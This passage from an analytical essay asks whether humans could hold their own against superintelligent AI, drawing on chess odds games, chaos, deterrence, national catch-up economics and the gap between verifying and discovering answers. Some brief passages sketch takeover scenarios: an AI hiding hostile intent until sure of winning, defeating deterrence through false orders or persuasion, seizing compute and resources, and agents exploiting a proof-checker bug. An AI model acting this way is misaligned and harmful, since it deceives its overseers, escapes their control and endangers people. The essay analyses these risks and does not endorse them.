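| 90% | about 35 points |
| 50% | about 191 points |
| 10% | about 510 points |
| 1% | about 920 points |

A player who draws half her games against perfect play is therefore within 191 points of it.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw, but nobody has proved it. Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time. Without a perfect player to test against, researchers have to guess how often today's programs would draw with one.

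The computer scientist Kenneth Regan guesses at the rating of perfect chess play in course notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% against every possible opponent, equivalent to drawing half the games and losing the rest. He finds it plausible that the best chess programs already meet this standard given enough time, if they vary their moves slightly so that nobody can prepare a trap. In that case, no player could have a rating above the 3800s. He treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, also puts the limit at about 4000, because he thinks a player of that strength could always steer the game to a draw.

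Regan also tried to estimate the limit from human games. As players get stronger, they choose the computer's preferred move more often and make smaller errors. Extending the trend in agreement to 100% gave a rating above 5,000, while extending the trend in errors to zero gave only about 3,200 in one set of games. He warns that his data provide little evidence about play above 3,100, so the range depends mainly on his judgement about draws.

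The rating of perfect play also depends on the opposition. A player who only avoids losing moves might choose safe but dull ones and let weaker opponents draw. Another might choose the safe moves that cause its opponents the most trouble. Both would be perfect in Zermelo's sense, but the second would win more games against imperfect players and earn a higher rating.

### Why the ceiling does not protect people

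The best human chess players have ratings of about 2,850. Against a program rated 3,550, such a player should score about 1.7 points in a hundred games. If perfect play has a rating of 3,800, she should score about 0.4 points against it. Making the program perfect would therefore lower her score by little more than one point in a hundred games. The extra intelligence would hardly matter, but only because she was already losing almost every game.

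Draws become common only near the top of the rating scale. An uploaded grandmaster would need a rating of about 3,610 to draw half her games against perfect play. If extra compute helped her as much as it has helped chess programs, about 73 points per doubling, she would need ten or eleven doublings to reach that rating. She could then draw about half her games even against AI systems with far more compute, because they could not play better than perfectly.

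How close people can come to perfect play depends on the game. Almost anyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In checkers, the world champion Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, so he probably played almost perfectly. No human comes close in chess. Politics, war and business allow many more moves than chess, which suggests that people are even further from perfect play in them.

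### How much an advantage in material is worth

A weaker player can also survive by starting with more resources. Chess players even out a mismatch by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which they call giving odds. These games show how much extra material it takes to offset a given advantage in skill.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1,100, describes playing the engine Stockfish 14 with various material advantages. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, titotal and the engine split four games. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to win one.

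The winning method was to trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30. After both sides lose their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18. The lead has grown from 30% to 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with. titotal concludes that an advantage in resources can be too large for any intelligence to overcome.

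However, Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, so when it is far behind, it gives little weight to traps that a strong player would avoid but an amateur would miss. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing itself, has special versions for odds games, most with networks trained for the purpose. These versions do much better, as the results below show. Blitz games give each player a few minutes, and slow games an hour or more.

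| Human's opening advantage | Speed | Human player | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | slow | Joel Benjamin | 4.5–3.5 |
| Knight | blitz | Fabiano Caruana | 0.5–8.5 |
| Knight | blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 2–14 |
| Rook | blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 4.5–9.5 |
| Rook | slow | 17 players, average rating about 2,170 | 9–22 |
| Queen for a knight | blitz | Jeffery Xiong | 20–14 |

All the named players are grandmasters, and Caruana and Nakamura each ranked second in the world when they played at knight odds. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run Leela's odds project, reported the first two results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Nakamura lost heavily (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025), but he did better than earlier opponents from the world's top 50, who scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version (Chessdom,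 *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*). Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected an extra rook to make more difference than it did.

Leela gave up a queen for only a knight against Xiong. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that more than a dozen other masters and grandmasters tried for the prize he won, but none reached an even score. Leela often aimed for blocked positions, in which its opponents could make progress only by giving material back.

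Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers the slow games at rook odds. In it, Kaufman estimates that, with plenty of time, a player rated about 2,400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. He suspects that a player with two extra knights would need a rating of about 2,000. The amateur rated 1,100 broke even against Stockfish with a similar advantage of two extra bishops. The samples are small and the conditions differed, but Leela's training for odds games probably explains much of that 900-point difference. A test of whether resources protect humans can therefore overstate the protection if nobody has prepared the AI system for the situation.

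More time to think helped the human players a great deal. Kaufman found that Leela, playing at rook odds, performed about 600 points better in blitz than in slow games, though it moved quickly in both. The grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six and drew four of ten blitz games with an extra knight, but won one and drew three of his other four games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

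Even with time and an extra rook, the players in Jerusalem had to play almost perfectly to win. Every winner scored at least 97% on an accuracy measure based on Stockfish's analysis, and some players who scored above 90% lost. Leela gradually reduced their advantage until one serious mistake made the game close.

An advantage in material is also worth less to a weak player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a strong master but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Resources would likewise protect humans only to the extent that humans knew how to use them.

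### Limits of prediction

Chess has fixed rules and no random disturbances. Outside games, tiny errors can grow until prediction fails, and intelligence cannot prevent this. In a calculation for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger considers a simplified pinball table with three round discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the others. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

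Each disc is curved, so a small error in where the ball hits changes the angle at which it leaves, and the error keeps growing on the way to the next disc. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least

2 × distance between discs ÷ radius = 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5

An initial error the width of an atom, 10^(-10) metres, grows to 10^(-10) × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 metres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Quantum mechanics rules out a useful improvement in the prediction, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

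Extra precision helps very little in such a system. A launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would allow about six predictable bounces, and one 10,000 times as accurate would allow about 12.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which avoids the part of the table where its path is unpredictable. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point with a remark often attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Someone balancing a broom on her palm doesn't know which way it will tip in ten seconds, but she keeps it upright by correcting each small movement, and faster reactions make this easier. Chaos is therefore a much greater obstacle to a fixed plan than to an AI system that can watch events and respond.

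### Single contests and long series

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the writer Erik Hoel uses lost positions to argue that people need not fear a superintelligence. He imagines an AI a hundred times as intelligent as a human at everything people do. He argues that an ordinary player would beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game about gathering resources and building armies, he thinks great human players would win consistently if the AI started 30 seconds late. He also imagines a contest in which one agent must conquer the whole world without dying, and argues that no strategy could reliably succeed. He asks how an agent that cannot predict next week's weather could conquer the world, and thinks humanity is too numerous, chaotic and rich in resources for any lone agent to defeat.

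Some positions are beyond rescue, as Hoel says, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones, and his StarCraft example is a guess. For decades, it seemed obvious that a chess master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game, but Leela has since beaten several masters at those odds. The attacker may also choose when the contest begins. One reader of titotal's post objects that a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. And at technological maturity, AI systems might control most of the world's compute and machinery, which would leave humans with far fewer resources.

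Gwern argues that even small advantages can have large effects when contests repeat. The Elo formula predicts that a 2016 chess engine would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human in history, at his peak. If the engine won each game independently with 94% probability, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Much smaller advantages also add up, but more slowly. A party that wins 51% of individual contests will win most of 1,001 contests about 74% of the time, and most of 10,001 contests about 98% of the time.

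Hoel's examples are single contests that the AI starts from a hopeless position, so they do not conflict with Gwern's argument about long series. Whether Hoel's examples or Gwern's argument applies to humans and AI systems depends on how often they compete and whether winning one contest gives an advantage in the next. Chess players start each game with all their pieces even after a loss, but a company that loses a customer or a country that loses territory has fewer resources for the next contest.

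### Deterrence

Nuclear deterrence can make superiority almost worthless. Once a state can survive a first attack and still destroy its enemy's cities, it gains little from a larger arsenal, and its enemy gains little from having ten times as many weapons. For decades, China had at most a few hundred warheads while the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands between them. Neither launched a nuclear attack on China, though they may also have had other reasons not to.

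A hypothetical example shows why superiority helps so little. Suppose a defender has 200 warheads and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one before the defender can launch it. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

The calculation assumes that the warheads survive or fail independently, but an intelligent attacker would look for a weakness they all share. It might send false orders through the command network, find a way to track every submarine at once, or persuade the people in charge not to fire. Superior intelligence probably helps much more in finding such a weakness than in attacking 200 separate targets. Deterrence is therefore safer when the weapons have different designs and crews and do not all depend on the same network.

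To deter AI systems, humans would also need to threaten something the systems value and cannot move out of reach. AI systems that depended on a few large data centres would have a lot to lose. If they had copies on many planets, humans might be unable to do them serious harm. Humans might also hesitate to carry out the threat if they needed the same power stations and networks to survive.

### Persuasion and forecasting

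The argument that people are already close to the ceiling is most plausible for tasks whose results depend on something no one controls. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave two examples, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments and tournaments in 2026 have begun to test this prediction.

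The persuasion results are evidence against the prediction but do not refute it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than these experts, even when the experts chose the topics, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

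The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they could supply and how quickly. After coaching, the experts tied with an AI system that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. That fits the idea that people are close to a ceiling on how persuasive a single message can be. But outside an experiment, nobody would make the AI system slow down. Giving to a children's charity is not clearly against the donor's interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim remains open. A listener with her own AI adviser might be harder to persuade.

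AI forecasters have improved quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

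Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches and cautions that they do not prove equality. It attributes the AI systems' success mainly to how much research they can do, since they do in half an hour what would take the author a week. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions. It is less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, on which AI systems had done significantly worse about a year earlier.

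AI systems that match the best human forecasters could be just below a ceiling. But human results suggest that ordinary forecasters, at least, were far below any ceiling. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If world events were as chaotic as Heninger's pinball, looking five times as far ahead would be almost impossible, because going from 6 predictable bounces to 30 would take about 6 × 10^16 times the precision. Superforecasters might still be near a limit, and the next few years of tournaments should show whether AI systems clearly outperform them.

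A small lead in accuracy can be valuable even near a ceiling. A forecaster who staked a tenth of her money on each of 1,000 successive even-money bets, with a 55% chance of winning each one, would typically end up with about 150 times what she started with. In practice, the market would not accept ever larger bets at the same odds. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Luck may explain much of that, since it was the sixth-best return in the market's history. Another AI forecasting company, FutureSearch, had made 6% since June.

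### When a weaker party is safe

A weaker party is safe if it can follow a strategy that works whatever the stronger party does. The contest must be small and well understood for anyone to find such a strategy, but someone else can find it for the weaker party. The checkers database fits into 237 gigabytes, so a novice with a laptop and Schaeffer's program could draw with the most intelligent AI system that physics allows. No one has yet solved chess, so she would have no such guarantee there.

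The rules must also stay fixed. An attacker who steals the key to a code instead of guessing it has switched to a contest where intelligence helps more. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, the AI agents that exploited a bug in a proof checker also succeeded by getting around the intended rules. At technological maturity, few inventions would remain that could change a contest, but humans might still not know everything that existing technology allowed.

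Finally, the weaker party must not start from a lost position. It also needs enough time and skill to keep its position, since Leela's opponents often lost games they began with a winning advantage. The weaker party is safer in a contest that starts afresh each time than in one where its losses accumulate.

Guarding a secret key or dividing a fixed sum under an enforced rule can come close to meeting all these conditions. Wars and open markets rarely do, because they allow too many moves for anyone to list, and a party that loses one round usually enters the next with fewer resources.

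## What catch-up between nations shows about closing gaps

Some countries that started far behind have closed much of the gap. Income per head in South Korea was roughly a tenth of the American level in 1960 and is about two-thirds of it today. One economic model implies that a follower catches up completely once the frontier of technology stops moving, as it would at technological maturity. But historically, many countries have stayed far behind even in their use of old technologies.

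### Why followers can grow faster

In a 1952 essay, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that backwardness has advantages. A latecomer can install the newest machines without paying for the failed experiments behind them. Germany and Russia industrialised later than Britain but in larger and faster steps. They also found substitutes for what they lacked. Large banks in Germany and the state in Russia supplied capital that British manufacturers had raised privately.

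The economist Moses Abramovitz added in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) that followers can use these advantages only if they have what he called social capability, which includes an educated population and institutions that can organise and finance large businesses. A country therefore has the greatest potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". Japan after the Second World War fits this description, because bombing had destroyed many of its factories but its engineers still had their knowledge.

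### The Nelson–Phelps model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, put the idea into equations. They compare A, the level of technology that producers use, with T, the level they would use if every new technique spread instantly. Each year, producers close a fixed share of the distance:

yearly change in A = f × (T - A)

Here f is the absorption rate. Nelson and Phelps expect it to rise with education, because better-educated American farmers tended to adopt innovations earlier. The frontier, T, grows at a constant rate g.

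Let s be the follower's technology as a share of the frontier, or A/T. Absorption raises this share, and growth of the frontier lowers it:

yearly change in s = f × (1 - s) - g × s

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which gives

s = f/(f + g)

The table shows the result for a follower that absorbs 2% of the distance each year.

| Growth of the frontier (g) | Follower's long-run share of the frontier |
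|---|---|
| 110% a year, compounded continuously (a tripling every year) | about 2% |
| 4% a year | 33% |
| 2% a year | 50% |
| 1% a year | 67% |
| none | 100% |

The first row uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate of how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient. At that pace, a follower with a typical national absorption rate would fall to a very small fraction of the frontier's level. In the last row, the follower catches up completely, however far behind it started. The gap halves every 0.69/f years, or about every 35 years if f is 2%. A follower that starts at half the frontier's level would reach 75% of it after 35 years and 95% after 115.

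This is the best formal argument that the capability gap would close at maturity. Any absorption rate above zero would eventually bring parity, though a low rate would take longer. Nelson and Phelps also offer a simpler model, in which the follower always uses the frontier technology of a fixed number of years ago. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, a follower 20 years behind has 67% of the frontier's level of technology. If the frontier stopped, the follower would catch up in 20 years.

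In the main model, followers gain the most each year when they are furthest behind. This is doubtful for a follower that understands almost nothing of what the leader does. The economists Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel studied an alternative in which a large gap also makes absorption harder. In its simplest form, the equation becomes

yearly change in s = f × s × (1 - s) - g × s

Now the follower's share falls towards zero if the frontier grows at least as fast as the absorption rate, f. The gap still closes once the frontier stops, but much more slowly. If f is 2% a year, a follower at 2% of the frontier would need about 195 years to reach half of it, compared with 34 in the Nelson–Phelps model. Humans could therefore fall very far behind while AI was improving quickly, then take centuries to recover.

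Both versions also assume that followers can obtain the leading technology. Nelson and Phelps define the frontier as the stock of knowledge available to innovators, so their model does not include a rival leader with its own interests. A leader that keeps its knowledge secret lowers f, and if f falls to zero, the gap freezes.

### Arrival and depth of use

A country can obtain a technology quickly and still use little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri separately measured when technologies arrived and how intensively countries used them over two centuries. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years later than Britain, while computers reached Vietnam only 11 years later than the United States. But as these adoption lags converged, poor countries fell further behind rich ones in how intensively they used each technology.

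In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri estimate that these two trends account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and shallow use explains it in the twentieth. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries typically differ about five times as much in their use of a given technology as in income per head.

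More recent data give some grounds for optimism. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, examined 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average adoption lag fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000, yet developing economies still use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The gap in use has kept widening for older technologies but has begun to close for those introduced since 2000, perhaps because digital products are easier to spread.

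The older technologies are only a partial test of what happens at maturity, because rich countries kept growing and buying more appliances and vehicles, which raised the standard of full use. But they show that a technology can be old, well understood and publicly documented without being equally available to everyone. Engineers have understood how to generate and distribute electricity since the 1880s, yet more than 600 million people still have none. Lack of knowledge is rarely the obstacle, since a village also needs power lines, a working utility and enough income to pay the bills.

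The same could happen with uploading. Every country might have a clinic that offers it within a few years of its invention, but parity for humanity as a whole would depend on how many people could use it.

Countries catch up mostly by adopting technologies that already exist. Comin and Mestieri (2014) note that a few countries do most of the world's research and development, and that most companies elsewhere are well behind the technological frontier. Humans at technological maturity would be in a similar position, since they would not have to invent anything that AI systems had already developed.

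### Incomes since the 1990s

Until the mid-1990s, poor countries as a group were not catching up with rich ones. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021), the economists Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian find that poorer countries have since grown faster on average than richer ones, and that middle-income countries have done especially well.

Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You reach a similar result in *Converging to Convergence* (2021). The income gap between countries widened by about 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and narrowed by about 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. At the later rate, the gap would take about a century to halve.

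The two teams disagree about the cause. Kremer, Willis and You credit both faster growth in poor countries and slower growth in rich ones. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian think faster growth in poor countries explains most of it. If slower growth at the frontier did contribute, the recent convergence is weak evidence for the Nelson–Phelps prediction. But growth in rich countries slowed by only about a percentage point, which is a small change compared with the frontier stopping altogether.

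Convergence has also proved fragile. The World Bank reported in 2024 that incomes in half of the 75 countries eligible for its cheapest loans had grown more slowly than those of rich economies since 2020. It was the first time this century that so many of them had fallen further behind.

South Korea shows how rapid catch-up can be. Its companies licensed foreign designs, hired foreign engineers and took products apart to learn how they worked, while the government subsidised firms that met export targets. In 1983 Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from the American company Micron. About ten years later, Samsung was the world's largest producer of memory chips.

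Argentina had access to much the same foreign technology but fell behind. Its income per head was about 70% of the American level in 1913 and is about a third today. Economists disagree about how much to blame coups, inflation, trade barriers or weak schooling. If technological maturity had arrived in 1913, Argentina would have started from a better position than Korea did in 1960, but that would not have guaranteed that it kept absorbing new technology.

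### When leaders obstruct

Leading countries usually profit from selling civilian technology, but they often try to keep weapons from their rivals. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, with the help of plans that spies had stolen. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine have them.

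The basic physics of a fission bomb has been public for decades, and dozens of countries could probably build one, but most have not. Existing nuclear powers restricted the supply of enriched uranium and the machines that make it. They also offered protection to allies that gave up their programmes and threatened others with sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Some countries decided they were safer without the bomb, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built.

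In the Nelson–Phelps model, a technology that hardly changes should eventually spread to everyone. Nuclear weapons did not, because the leading countries and some of the followers kept the rate of adoption close to zero. A similar effort to stop humans from enhancing themselves could restrict compute, much as nonproliferation efforts restrict enriched uranium. An uploaded person needs a large and continuous supply of compute, and whoever controls the chip factories could cut her off even if the uploading software were public.

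Imitation can also be hard when nobody obstructs it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that copying them takes much of the industrial experience needed to invent them. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, in 1906, and Germany launched its first two years later. By contrast, China struggled for years to build a fighter comparable to the American F-22, despite extensive espionage. A stolen drawing of a jet engine does not show how to cast its blades without flaws, and the engineers who can do this may be unable to put all they know into words.

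China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 fighters, so complexity delayed its catch-up but did not prevent it. Delay might still matter a great deal at maturity. If technology became so complex that f fell to 0.2%, the gap would take about 350 years to halve, and AI systems could claim most of the nearby resources in that time.

### A leading and a following AI economy

The Nelson–Phelps model leaves out the ways in which a lead can feed on itself. The economist Tobias Sytsma included them in a RAND study of two rival economies that use advanced AI. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI quality, in how widely each deploys AI and in computing hardware. Once the leader's initial head start fades, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the gaps close:

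yearly change in quality gap = λ₁ × quality gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λ₂ × deployment gap

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself as the follower imitates the leader. β measures how much developers learn from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. If both λs are negative, the gaps still grow when

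β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

For example, if each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, the right-hand side is 0.04. The gaps close if β and ρ are both 0.1, which makes their product 0.01, but grow if both are 0.3, which makes it 0.09. When hardware is scarce, the gaps can also grow through a second loop, in which the leader earns more, buys more hardware and learns more from running it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different parameters, head starts and speeds of investment. Depending on the last two, 20% to 24% of runs returned to parity, while 39% to 62% produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In 96% of these extreme cases, better AI directly helped the leader improve its AI faster (λ₁ was positive).

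These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ₁ evenly from -0.30 to 0.50, which built a self-reinforcing lead into about five-eighths of the runs. He chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values, and he presents the results as possible outcomes. He also notes that if imitation became easier as the gap grew, the runaway gaps would level off at some large size.

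At maturity, with almost nothing left to discover, λ₁ could no longer be positive, and β would be close to zero because wider use would teach developers little. In Sytsma's equations, every gap then shrinks for almost any values of the other parameters within his ranges. His illustrative "scaling wall" scenario comes close to this case, and in it the follower quickly returns to parity.

That outcome depends on Sytsma's assumption that the leader's hardware advantage fades by roughly 10% to 37% a year when nothing renews it, a range based on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. The assumption is reasonable while a follower can still buy land, energy and materials, but it would fail if AI systems had already taken most of the resources within reach.

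Sytsma also simulated a follower that tried to slow the leader down after the leader's income had reached five times its own. A broad campaign against the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in only 3% to 12% of runs where the lead was self-reinforcing, depending on the campaign's intensity, and in 30% to 93% of runs where it wasn't. Acting earlier generally worked better, so people who want guaranteed access to enhancement or compute would probably do better to secure it before AI systems pull far ahead.

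### Open-weight models

Competition between AI developers already provides a small-scale example of catch-up. Some companies sell access to closed models, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag, using an index that combines many tests of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

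The lag rises to six months if catching up means that an open-weight model must score higher than the older closed one. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, so open-weight models had not moved closer to closed ones since then.

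The true lag may be longer, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests and companies sometimes keep their best closed models private. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

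A short lag can still leave a large capability gap when the frontier moves quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in a June 2026 comparison that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

This pattern resembles the simpler Nelson–Phelps model, in which the follower trails by a fixed time. If closed models stopped improving, open-weight models might match them within a year. But the lag has varied. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with a capable, slightly weaker one.

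The example is of little relevance to biological humans, because both groups of developers build the same kind of system on similar chips. It is more relevant to uploaded people, who might get a nearly current AI design for free, but not the hardware to run it.

### Where the analogy fails

People in follower countries had the same kind of minds as people in leading countries, so a Korean engineer with a good education and enough practice could learn anything an American engineer knew. But nobody can speed up their own neurons by studying a faster mind. For people who keep unaltered brains, f is zero, and the gap stays open even if the frontier never moves again.

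People who accept enhancement or uploading could absorb new capabilities much faster than any nation has absorbed foreign technology. AI systems could do the engineering, and people would not need to understand the procedure, just as patients do not need to understand surgery. But AI systems or their owners would have to allow it, which is one of the conditions for parity. The United States gave South Korea aid and opened its market to Korean goods partly because it wanted an ally in the Cold War. AI systems might have no comparable reason to strengthen humans, unless they valued human interests or competed with one another for human support.

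Knowledge also leaked between nations because individuals profited from moving it. Britain prohibited skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater memorised how the machinery worked, left in 1789, and built a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island. Such leaks could be rarer among AI systems that shared the same goals or that one owner monitored closely. But a leak would be worth more at maturity than it was in Slater's time, because no later invention would make the leaked design obsolete.

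A country can catch up completely in technology and still be much smaller than the leader. Singapore is at least as rich per head as the United States and can buy most of the same technology, but it has about six million people, and the American economy is roughly fifty times as large. Equal technology would not let it win a war against the United States. Humans who adopted every AI design would be in a similar position if AI systems controlled most of the compute and matter.

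## What weaker minds gain because checking is easier than discovering

People who never catch up with AI systems can still use what those systems discover, if they can tell good answers from bad ones. Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, so a mind can sometimes check answers it could never have found.

Factoring shows how large the difference can be. In 2020 six researchers set a record by factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public list of challenges, into two 125-digit primes. The search took about 2,700 core-years, or the work of one processor core for 2,700 years. A computer can check the answer by multiplying the two primes, which takes less than a millionth of a second. Finding the factors took more than 8 × 10^16 times as much computing as checking them. A patient person could do the check with a pencil, since long multiplication would take 125 × 125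 = 15,625 single-digit products. With two 1,000-digit primes, the search becomes practically impossible (Cook, 2024, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*), but the check still takes a split second.

### P and NP

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. Deciding whether a large sudoku has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

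Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* still listed the question as unsolved in late November 2026. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* reports that most computer scientists expect them to differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. No one has proved that factoring is hard either, and a large enough quantum computer would make it easy.

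AI systems have begun to produce results related to this question. Anthropic's Claude produced a claimed proof that two algebraic counterparts of P and NP differ, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the proof does not settle P versus NP. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic puzzle in NP takes exponentially many steps to solve. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true. If the disproof is right, some searches are easier than those experts thought, though P and NP could still differ.

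Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that P ≠ NP would not distinguish humans from machines, because it would limit both. It would, however, leave many answers that a strong mind can find and a weak one can only check. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2^n steps to solve and n^2 steps to check. A laptop performs around 10^15 steps in a day, enough to solve problems up to size 50. An AI system with 2 × 10^25 times as much compute, the ratio of the Sun's output to a brain's power, could solve problems only up to size 134 in the same time. The laptop could check that answer in about 18,000 steps, and in a day it could check an answer to a problem of size 30 million. For problems like this, an AI system's lead in compute does not prevent a weaker party from checking its answers.

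If P equals NP and someone finds a fast enough method for solving NP problems, weaker parties could find many answers for themselves. But they could also lose the codes and digital signatures that protect them, because these rely on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A proof alone might change little, because a method that took n^100 steps would count as efficient by the definition of P but be too slow ever to run on a problem of useful size.

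### Questioning a stronger mind

A certificate is written evidence that the checker reads alone. A checker who can also ask unpredictable questions can verify more. For example, a woman who cannot tell two wines apart can test a taster who says he can. She tosses a coin to choose a wine, pours it out of his sight and asks him which it is, then repeats this 20 times. If he is guessing, his chance of answering correctly every time is about one in a million, so a perfect score can convince her that the wines differ even though she cannot taste the difference.

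Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. A verifier with limited time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that

IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems for which interactive proofs exist. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more, such as deciding which player can force a win in many board games of limited length.

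The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Say the prover claims to know what this formula adds up to over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1:

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + 4xy

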